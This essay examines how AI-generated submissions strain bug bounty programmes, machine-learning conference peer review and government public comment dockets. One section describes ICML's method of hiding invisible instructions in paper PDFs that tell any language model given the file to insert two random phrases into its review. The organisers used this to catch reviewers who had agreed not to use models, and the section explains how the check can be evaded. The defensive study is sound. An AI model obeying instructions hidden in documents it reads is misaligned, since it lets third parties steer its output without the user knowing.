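Whether this was a good batch depends on whether the channel is meant for all bugs or only for vulnerabilities. Forty-one of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities, as the email had claimed, and all five were rated LOW. The rest were mostly bugs that no user had run into. In ordinary reports earlier in the year, the share that were bugs but not vulnerabilities had averaged about 43%. Part of the gap exists because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable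 with the 15 or 16% of the spring.

A test case that reproduces a program's misbehaviour doesn't show whether the misbehaviour could hurt anyone, and AI tools have been unreliable at judging that. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one of them was a vulnerability.

Stenberg concluded that the 45 reports were of high quality but classed far too many things as vulnerabilities. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. But Anthropic had also found the serious flaw in October, so dropping a sender because most of its reports are minor could mean missing a serious one. In early December the service sent another 25 findings, all rated LOW, and the team put them aside until after the release planned for 9 December.

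### Google asks for proof, then stops taking reports

Google's bug bounty for its open-source software began in August 2022. It covers projects such as the programming language Go and pays between $100 and $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

In March 2026 Google said the programme was seeing a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some gave hallucinated accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that hardly affected security or were in code that never runs. Google cancelled some of the lower rewards and asked for stronger evidence, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

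Google said "we will now require higher-quality proof", which some of the press described as a ban on AI-generated reports. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes that statement but opens by saying that Google will no longer accept AI-generated submissions. One form of proof that Google suggested was a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for feeding unusual inputs to open-source programs to try to make them crash. Someone who found a flaw with a language model and could reproduce it would still have met that requirement. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the policy, because only a ban requires the people reading reports to guess whether AI wrote them.

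Asking for stronger proof was not enough, and from 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that there had been "a significant rise in automated submissions", the "vast majority" of which were not valid. Google gave no figures. It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the way its software is built and distributed, and is processing all reports sent before October. It suggested that researchers try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source code, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

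The suggestion about patches makes sense if labour is scarce, because the sender then does some of the work. Google may be short of labour for reasons other than junk reports. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, say that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by real vulnerabilities that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and that this affects how Android security fixes reach users. Keverenge, who reports the remark, also says that an AI agent used by Google found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. GrapheneOS is not part of Google, so its account of what happens there deserves some caution.

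### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and others

The Internet Bug Bounty closed to new submissions on 27 March because researchers were finding real flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. HackerOne runs this fund, which has paid for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software since 2013. In its notice, HackerOne (2026) wrote that AI was helping people find flaws faster and more widely, and that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity" had shifted. Junk reports had little to do with the closure. The fund pays only after the software's maintainers have confirmed a flaw, fixed it and announced it, so a fabricated report should almost never earn a reward. The finder receives 80% of each reward and the project 20%, so most of the fund's money encouraged researchers to find more flaws.

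HackerOne's explanation may be incomplete. According to a news story carried by Blizine (2026), a journalist asked a spokesperson in May whether AI-generated reports had contributed to the pause and to smaller rewards. The spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that reward levels depend on what sponsors contribute. A lack of money can close a bounty programme. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, paused its own in an announcement titled *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

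Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for companies including OpenAI, had the opposite complaint. In March 2026 it said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, and blamed people who used AI agents to send many reports without checking them. Its later *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributed the growth almost entirely to low-quality submissions. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions more than quadrupled, but Bugcrowd's own figure describes the queue, which can quadruple even when arrivals rise by much less. In the earlier table of waiting times, an increase from five reports a week to eight is enough. Bugcrowd also sells a report-sorting service, so it gains if customers think the problem is large.

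Some programmes have stayed open and kept paying. In June, Apple began limiting how many reports each researcher can have open at once, after unverified AI findings swelled its queue. Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days or ask for more room (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Wordfence, a security company that pays for vulnerability reports, has seen its volume rise by 453% since October 2025. AI-assisted reports outnumbered the others in March and April, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The company pays the same whether or not a researcher used AI, which gives people little reason to lie about it, and its staff now use a team of AI agents to sort the reports.

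HackerOne gives its customers similar advice. After curl left the platform and returned, HackerOne recommended narrower rules about what to report and AI-assisted triage with a human check, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

### Why did the noise leave curl but not Google?

By April 2026, curl had almost no fabricated reports. Six months later Google was still getting mostly invalid ones, even though the people writing to both could use the same AI models. The programmes differ in several ways at once:

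| Programme | Period | Cash reward | What the readers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 2025 | Yes | About 5% confirmed |
| curl | February 2026 | No | Fewer reports, some slop |
| curl | March and April 2026 | No | Slop nearly gone, 15 to 16% confirmed |
| Bugcrowd | March 2026 | Yes | Queue up 334%, almost entirely from poor reports |
| Wordfence | October 2025 to spring 2026 | Yes | Volume up 453%, AI-assisted reports in the majority |
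| Google's open-source bounty | October 2026 | Yes | "Vast majority" of automated reports invalid |

Part of the contrast may come from how curl and Google classify reports. In curl's case, 15 or 16% of reports were vulnerabilities. If another 43% described ordinary bugs, then around 40% described no new problem, though Stenberg mentions that many reports were duplicates of each other. A company that counts only vulnerabilities as valid would have called about 84% of curl's reports invalid, and could have said of them in April what Google said of its own in October. In March, Google had complained about real mistakes in code that never runs, which Stenberg would call bugs and Google might call invalid. But it had also complained about hallucinated attacks, which had almost disappeared from curl's reports. Without percentages from Google, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is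 real.

The change of website is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the senders of junk reports had stopped only because they didn't know where to submit them in February, they should have resumed when the HackerOne form reopened in March. Some may have moved on to other targets in the meantime, but curl's month on GitHub can't explain why the junk didn't return through April or, with rare exceptions, for the rest of the year.

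The lack of a reward is a more plausible explanation for the drop in junk reports at curl. People who send speculative reports in the hope of payment gain nothing from an unpaid programme except perhaps some credit. Google, Apple and Bugcrowd's customers kept paying, and all complained about unverified reports after curl's had dried up. But people also send junk to projects that don't pay. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty told Stenberg that its slop had increased by 600%. In March, just as curl's junk reports were fading, volunteer maintainers were telling reporters that AI agents were flooding them with vague and mistaken reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The total volume of reports at curl doubled without a reward, so it didn't depend on one. A regulator that has never paid for reports shouldn't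 assume that this protects it from junk.

Better models probably explain much of the improvement at curl over time. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others had noticed the same rise in volume and quality, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said yes. The poll was informal and he knew many of those who answered, but it is unlikely that so many projects had all dropped a bounty that winter. Models also became good at writing reproducers, which lets even an unskilled sender discover that a supposed flaw isn't there. Better models alone can't explain a difference between two programmes in the same year, unless Google's senders used worse tools or used them more carelessly.

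The remaining possible explanation is a change in who sent reports. Perhaps people hoping for quick money gave up on curl when the reward ended, while researchers who wanted their name on a CVE stayed. In that case, ending the reward would have caused the change. But the people hoping for money could also have left because Stenberg had made curl famous for banning and mocking them. His decision to end the bounty was still drawing press interviews in mid-February, and no figure from curl separates the effect of the publicity from the effect of the money.

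Most likely, better models raised the quality of reports at many projects, and curl lost the people sending its worst reports sooner than Google did because it had stopped paying. Many projects have reported the improvement in quality, but there is little evidence beyond timing for the effect of ending payment. HackerOne could test this explanation, because nearly all of curl's reports from 2025 and from spring 2026 came through accounts on its site. If the accounts that sent fabricated flaws in 2025 came back in March with real ones, better models explain most of the change at curl. If those accounts stopped reporting to curl but continued at programmes that still paid, ending the reward explains most of it. People who opened new accounts after a ban would make the result less clear.

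## What happened to peer review?

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers to a fixed deadline. At the large machine-learning conferences, the people who write the papers also review them, whereas a curl maintainer who has to reject invented reports doesn't usually send them to other projects. For each paper submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the authors had to nominate one of themselves as a qualified reviewer. Anyone with four or more papers had to review or help run the conference, and those who neglected the job could have all their papers rejected, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

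This gives a conference a supply of readers that grows with the number of papers, which a security team lacks. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that when submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. But Verma points out that graduate students and other junior researchers do much of the reviewing, unpaid. They have their own papers to finish, and the language model that helps them write can also write their reviews. If a reviewer pastes in a paper and submits the output, the organisers receive a finished review on time, but possibly nobody has read the paper.

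### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Machine-learning conferences were growing quickly long before language models could write a paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 67 submissions in 2013 and 11,603 in 2025, according to a table that Hiemstra (2026) reposted. That is an average increase of about 54% a year. Submissions then rose 68% to 19,490 for the 2026 conference and roughly tripled to about 60,000 for the 2027 conference.

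At the earlier average growth rate, ICLR 2027 would have received about 30,000 papers, roughly 30,000 fewer than it did. That difference is only a rough guide to what AI added. The average includes years when the conference was tiny and could easily double, so it probably overstates the growth to expect now. Language models may also have contributed to the growth before 2026. And conferences count some of the same papers, because authors send rejected work to the next deadline. At ICML 2026 alone, 18,109 papers were rejected or withdrawn.

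Theoretical computer science offers a cleaner comparison. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. The number of people who can prove theorems is unlikely to have doubled in a year, and STOC had just introduced rules meant to keep submissions down. Submissions to two related conferences grew by 50% and 66% over the same period. AI is the most plausible cause of most of this increase, though nobody has counted how much came from newcomers rather than established theorists writing more.

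### One review in five at ICLR

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of oddly wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward on social media to anyone who would scan ICLR's submissions for machine-written text. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, responded the next day and then scanned all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*.

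Pangram classed 15,899 ICLR reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The share was much lower for papers. About 1% were fully machine-written, according to daily.dev's summary of the *Nature* report, and 9% were more than half machine-written. These figures may leave out some fully machine-written papers, because ICLR had already rejected and removed a number of them.

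For papers, the detector splits the text into segments, classifies each one, and reports the share that look machine-written. For reviews, Pangram used a newer model that sorts a whole text into five classes: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. The company tested that model on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT. It wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 human reviews as lightly edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it labeled none as fully AI-generated. Pangram gains if conferences believe they have a problem, and Emi ends by urging them to adopt AI detection.

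The 2022 test is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes untouched human writing for a machine's, but it can't show how often the detector mistakes a reviewer's own opinion, polished by a model, for a review the model wrote. That mistake matters more because ICLR allowed polishing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which polished human reviews were often classified as machine-written. The share of reviews with no human thought behind them could therefore be well below 21%.

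Even so, the effect on authors could have been large. ICLR papers averaged 3.9 reviews each, or 3.1 without those that Pangram classed as fully machine-written. If these reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews received at least one, and about 20% received two or more.

Some of the reviews that authors shared online were careless. One complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the model couldn't process the figures, and another included the chatbot's introductory remarks. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* gives these examples and also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews that Pangram classed as entirely machine-written. On average, though, Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to the model. Earlier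 analyses had found that machine-written reviews were harsher. Scores could also differ if generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use a model.

ICLR's rules required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of a language model and to take responsibility for what it wrote. In its response to the complaints, ICLR said it was already rejecting papers with invented references and would use detectors to find more suspects. It would impose a penalty only if one of the senior researchers who supervise reviewers also found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference that doesn't exist. Reviewers who posted such material could have their own papers rejected. In the announcement, ICLR did not say how many papers it had rejected or how many reviewers it had punished. The checks also added work for the supervisors. Reviewers already had an average of five papers to assess in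 two weeks, according to Slashdot.

### Hidden instructions at ICML

ICML 2026 let its reviewers choose between two rules. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. Authors could require the ban for their own papers. Nobody who strongly preferred to use a model was assigned to the ban, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

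The organisers then checked whether reviewers had kept their word. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, software picked two random phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model given the file to include both phrases in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of making even one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban.

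ICML found 795 reviews written with a model by 506 people who had agreed not to use one. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. ICML could reject papers as a penalty only because these reviewers were also authors, and the penalty fell on their co-authors too. The quality of the papers played no part in the rejections. Agarwal and colleagues say they didn't judge the quality of the reviews either, and acted only because the reviewers had broken their agreement.

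ICML treats hidden instructions as an abuse when authors use them to influence reviews. Hidden instructions can also help check whether a reviewer used a model. Unlike an AI-text detector, they give evidence that the reviewer used one on that particular file, and fluent or formal prose can't trigger them.

Checks that hide an instruction in the PDF, telling a model to include certain phrases in its review, miss many AI-written reviews. A reviewer can delete the instruction or reword the output to remove the phrases. Some models ignored the instruction in tests, though most followed it more than 80% of the time. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues write that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and copy the answer.

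The 506 reviewers the conference caught were fewer than one in 20 of those under the ban. In a later survey, Kim and colleagues excluded people who had been caught, and 165 of the 732 remaining respondents who said they were under the ban (22.5%) admitted to using a model. They often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. The true rate could be higher, because the survey was voluntary and drew an unusually high share of reviewers who had won awards for their work. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through the detector Pangram, which classed only 52.2% of those written for papers under the ban as human. The detector may be wrong about some of the rest, but both results suggest that most people who broke the rule were not caught.

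### Rejecting papers for how they were written

The 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used an AI detector to screen submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new technical results. The track's organisers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. In May or June, when most conferences would have been sending papers to reviewers, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 of the track's 969 submissions (18.4%) unread and ask authors to prove that another 123 had followed the rule.

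The organisers argued that an author who submits machine-written text leaves reviewers with the work of verifying it. They divided each paper into passages and ran each one through Pangram. It flagged at least nine-tenths of the passages in 42.7% of papers when passages were 250 to 350 words long, but in only 12.7% when they were about 100 words long. The organisers used the stricter test, with the shorter passages, for most of their decisions. They also tried 12 ways of using AI on passages from ten older papers. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the rule permitted and did flag the clearly forbidden ones, but ten passages are too few to measure a small error rate.

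Seventy-seven papers failed on the score alone. Another 79 had a slightly lower score and another warning sign, such as an author who had submitted several solo papers. The remaining 22 had at least half their passages flagged, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. Authors in the uncertain group could appeal by supplying a version history that showed their ideas before and after the AI edits. This saves reviewers' time, but an honest author who kept no drafts has little evidence to offer.

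Other organisers have relaxed their rules. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned machine-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026).

### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

STOC's organisers were worried about papers that might well be correct. Their *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee also expected many more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

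For 2027, the conference limits each author to five submissions. The organisers post papers publicly under their authors' names, which discourages people from sending unfinished drafts. Public posting also lets reviewers give a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, so the conference doesn't have to guess who wrote the text.

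Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's instructions allow AI to help with the slides, but a real author has to appear and speak. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and received 1,665. The limit of five may have prevented a larger increase, but it can't do much when thousands of people each send one or two papers. Watching every 25-minute video once would take about 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, not including the time needed to check proofs.

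Requiring a video tests whether the author understands the paper, not whether the paper is true. The requirement makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear and question the speakers. In a channel for safety reports, it could exclude someone who has found real evidence of danger but can't explain it.

An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invited authors to discuss their work on ten submissions headed for rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it, according to TMLR's blog. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the journal will require author interviews for some papers before full review. An automated system will conduct the interviews because the editors don't have time.

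### The case for letting machines help

Human reviewers missed serious mistakes before they had language models to help them. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which the organisers planted a flaw in a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws, so an overworked reviewer with a good model might catch more than the same reviewer without one.

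*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 of a system that suggested improvements to peer reviews. The system read each review about an hour after it was submitted, so reviewers had to form their own opinions before receiving suggestions. It couldn't change a review itself, and reviewers were free to ignore it. It handled more than 20,000 reviews, with feedback assigned at random. About 27% of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and assessors who didn't know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative.

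Models can also help authors before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors comments that reviewers never see. After ICML offered it, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, according to *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). The figure relies on authors' own reports about a free service, without a comparison group. If those reports are roughly right, the tool removes some errors before reviewers spend time on them.

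ICML 2026 ran a larger trial, which tested the two rules for reviewers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth to the complete ban and compared them with the rest:

| Outcome | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
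| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Supervisors rated reviews slightly higher when limited AI use was allowed, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues controlled for review length. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded with useless text, so the supervisors may have been rewarding length. A second comparison randomised 1,920 reviewers instead of papers and found no difference in scores or in the rated quality of reviews.

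This result doesn't prove that models do no harm in reviewing, because the trial compared rules, and many reviewers broke them. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written among papers moved to the ban, and 37.0% among the others. The ban therefore changed only about one review in five, so any effect of AI use on scores would appear at about a fifth of its real size. If using a model raised a score by 0.2 points, the trial would have shown a difference of about 0.04, close to the smallest it could detect. Acceptance rates could also be equal even if reviewers chose different papers or the wrong ones.

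Several venues now keep AI reviews separate from human ones. TMLR gives each submission one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews. According to its *Call for Papers*, the AISTATS 2027 conference on AI and statistics plans to release an AI review to authors with the human reviews. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some trial of clearly labelled AI reviews and 29.9% opposed one. Labelling lets editors see how many people have assessed a paper, which they can't tell when reviewers submit AI-generated reviews under their own names.

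ICML's organisers would have learned little about this from their ordinary records. The main track produced 90,822 reviews, more than five per reviewer, and scores and confidence were almost the same whether or not the rules allowed reviewers to use a model. Anyone counting completed reviews would have thought the process was coping well with a record load. A regulator that counts closed reports could make the same mistake. It would learn more about whether its staff are still reading carefully by planting a few reports with known answers, as the organisers of the flaw experiment did.

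## What happened to public comments on proposed rules?

American officials who propose a rule have a problem like the one ICML's organisers had with finished reviews. The number of comments they receive is an unreliable measure of public opinion because it is easy to fake, and the law requires officials to consider what the comments say.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal rules, an agency publishes its proposal, takes public comments, and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final rule, a process lawyers call notice and comment. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that could change the decision if true. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative office, explains that an agency must consider every relevant matter commenters raise but doesn't have to change the rule in response to each one.

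If one engineer shows that a proposed rule requires a part that doesn't exist, the agency may have to write a careful reply. It can answer 100,000 comments that say only that the rule is bad with a single sentence. If the agency ignores the engineer, anyone who dislikes the rule can use that as an argument in court. Experts told the GAO they were concerned that commenters use the process to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and that groups with more resources take part more.

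### Why officials still notice the number

Marcum and Paine are former federal officials who had to read and answer comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), they point out that the act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. But a high count attracts the press and gives officials a rough idea of support or opposition. It can also distract from the few comments that would help improve the rule.

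Few proposed rules receive many comments. In a random sample of ten tax regulations that the GAO examined, half had received 11 comments or fewer, and the largest docket had 11,050. Marcum and Paine say that dockets rarely reach 100,000 comments, so one that does is likely to get news coverage.

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the public comment count on regulations.gov, the government's main site for comments, with a single comment. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the form asked people who attached a file how many others it represented. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. When they tested this on a land-management docket, the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received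 about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

### Why 10,000 different letters take longer than 10,000 copies

An official who receives 10,000 copies of one letter can use software to group them, then read one copy and anything people have added. If a language model writes 10,000 different versions instead, and each takes two minutes to read, the official needs about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, to read them all. Even if the first hundred seem to make the same point, any of the others could contain a new fact that the agency has to answer.

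Campaigners varied their letters before language models existed. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* describes form letters from 2017 that alternated phrases and keywords, which made them harder to identify than the identical letters sent in 2014. A template with five gaps and six phrases for each gap can produce 7,776 different letters, but software will find them all if it searches for the 30 interchangeable phrases. Letters from a language model may have no phrase in common for software to search for.

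### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates internet providers, proposed in 2017 to repeal the net neutrality rules. These barred providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the main figures from that investigation:

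| Sender | Position on repeal | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For | More than 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against | More than 7.7 million |
| A group the investigators couldn't identify | Against | More than 1.6 million |
| Everyone else | Both | About 4 million |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Fake comments were already cheap before language models. The models can't save a campaign like this much money, but they make it easier to word each comment differently.

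To find supporters of repeal, the organisers hired companies that collect people's contact details for advertisers. One advertising firm said that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to have a comment sent in their name. None of them had agreed, according to the attorney general's report, which BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* quotes. The firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier comment campaign.

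Internal documents showed that the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. In 2021, three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, and The Independent reported in 2023 that three more would pay $615,000.

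The FCC went ahead with the repeal, though fake comments against it outnumbered fake comments for it by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million. It is therefore hard to argue that the number of fake comments decided the outcome, but they made the totals useless as a guide to what the public wanted. Some were easy to spot because, as the Technology Policy Institute noted, the senders had relied heavily on a website that generates fake email addresses, a mistake that a more careful campaign might have avoided.

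### 20,000 emails in Southern California

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules that would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. Staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The district usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and returned them to a committee.

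Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He hasn't said who paid for the campaign.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff became suspicious and contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district reasonably called the result inconclusive. Based on the replies alone, the share of the 172 whose names were used without their knowledge could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. People who didn't reply may have written the emails and forgotten, or taken the district's message for a scam.

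Staff also found several emails that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. These emails are good reason to investigate, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 senders had agreed to take part. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, about one in 25 would have had to respond, which isn't an absurd rate for people who had supported similar causes.

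The evidence about AI is weaker still. Government Technology republished the *Los Angeles Times* investigation of the campaign as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline goes further than the article, which says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since told reporters that CiviClick used no AI tools in this campaign, though it does offer clients AI that personalises messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he didn't believe the denial. Neither Clevinger nor the campaigner has published evidence that would settle the question.

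Insiders at the district told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said much the same in a sponsored article, though he had an obvious reason to. But he told the newspaper that the emails were one part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The federal prosecutor for the region had also threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting. The rules would have passed if two members had switched their votes, so even a small influence could have mattered. Nobody has shown which members, if any, the emails persuaded.

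In March 2026, California lawmakers and local officials asked the state's attorney general to investigate AI "astroturf" campaigns, which are organised to look like spontaneous movements. According to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), it was still unknown whose identities the campaigns had used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law.

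### Two more cases with "AI" in the headlines

The evidence of false names is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where opponents of air-quality rules sent emails through a different platform, Speak4. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. According to a statement by the Sierra Club (2026), the *San Francisco Chronicle* then confirmed that at least ten of them (12%) had gone out under the names of people who hadn't consented. One man whose name appeared said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

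The emails went privately to board members, so the people named in them had little chance of finding out. An official may also reply to the supposed sender and remember her as an opponent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners learned that something was wrong with emails supporting a gas pipeline only when they wrote back to the constituents, who had no idea what they meant. CiviClick had also run that campaign.

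The Sierra Club calls the Bay Area emails an AI campaign, and Speak4 advertises AI tools. But a false name on a letter is not evidence of whether a model wrote it, as the 2017 fakes show. The emails also did not stop the Bay Area's rule on water heaters. The air district's board moved forward with the rule on 13 May 2026, according to Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a press release from a group that supported the rule.

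In Washington State, the disputed submissions were mostly online sign-ins rather than letters. Before a legislative hearing, people can register for or against a bill through an online form, and written testimony is optional. By the eve of a House committee hearing in February 2026, more than 100,000 names had appeared against a proposed income tax on millionaires, and fewer than 10,000 in favour or neutral, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). The names against the bill included a state senator who had co-sponsored it and a union official who, according to the record, had signed in at 4:32 in the morning.

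Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. It also counted 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). The total, 37,824, is the source of the figure in the headline of Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort*. The group had counted repeated names, so some duplicates could come from people who clicked twice or who share a name with someone else. A duplicate sign-in also does not show whether AI was involved.

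In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, Wilson (2026) also describes the campaign as apparently the first to rely on an AI-backed system. The duplicates, impersonated officials and odd hours are consistent with that description, but equally consistent with a simple script that fills in a form, or a few people with a list of names.

The committee's chair, a Democrat, was more careful. In her statement, Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), she referred to "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries and said the investigation was continuing. Opponents of the tax replied that the bill was unpopular regardless of what anyone had done with the sign-in list. Removing all 22,251 duplicates from the House total would still leave nearly 78,000 names against the bill.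 But the form doesn't appear to verify anyone's identity, so those could include false names that appeared only once. KUOW observes that sign-ins are usually a better guide to how well interest groups organise than to public opinion, though some lawmakers cite them anyway.

### The tax agency's AI-written comments

The clearest evidence that people use language models to write comments comes from the American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its August 2023 proposal about reporting sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, drew 44,821 posted comments. Some commenters volunteered that they had used AI, and GAO auditors confirmed this by reading the docket. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make it harder for officials to hear them.

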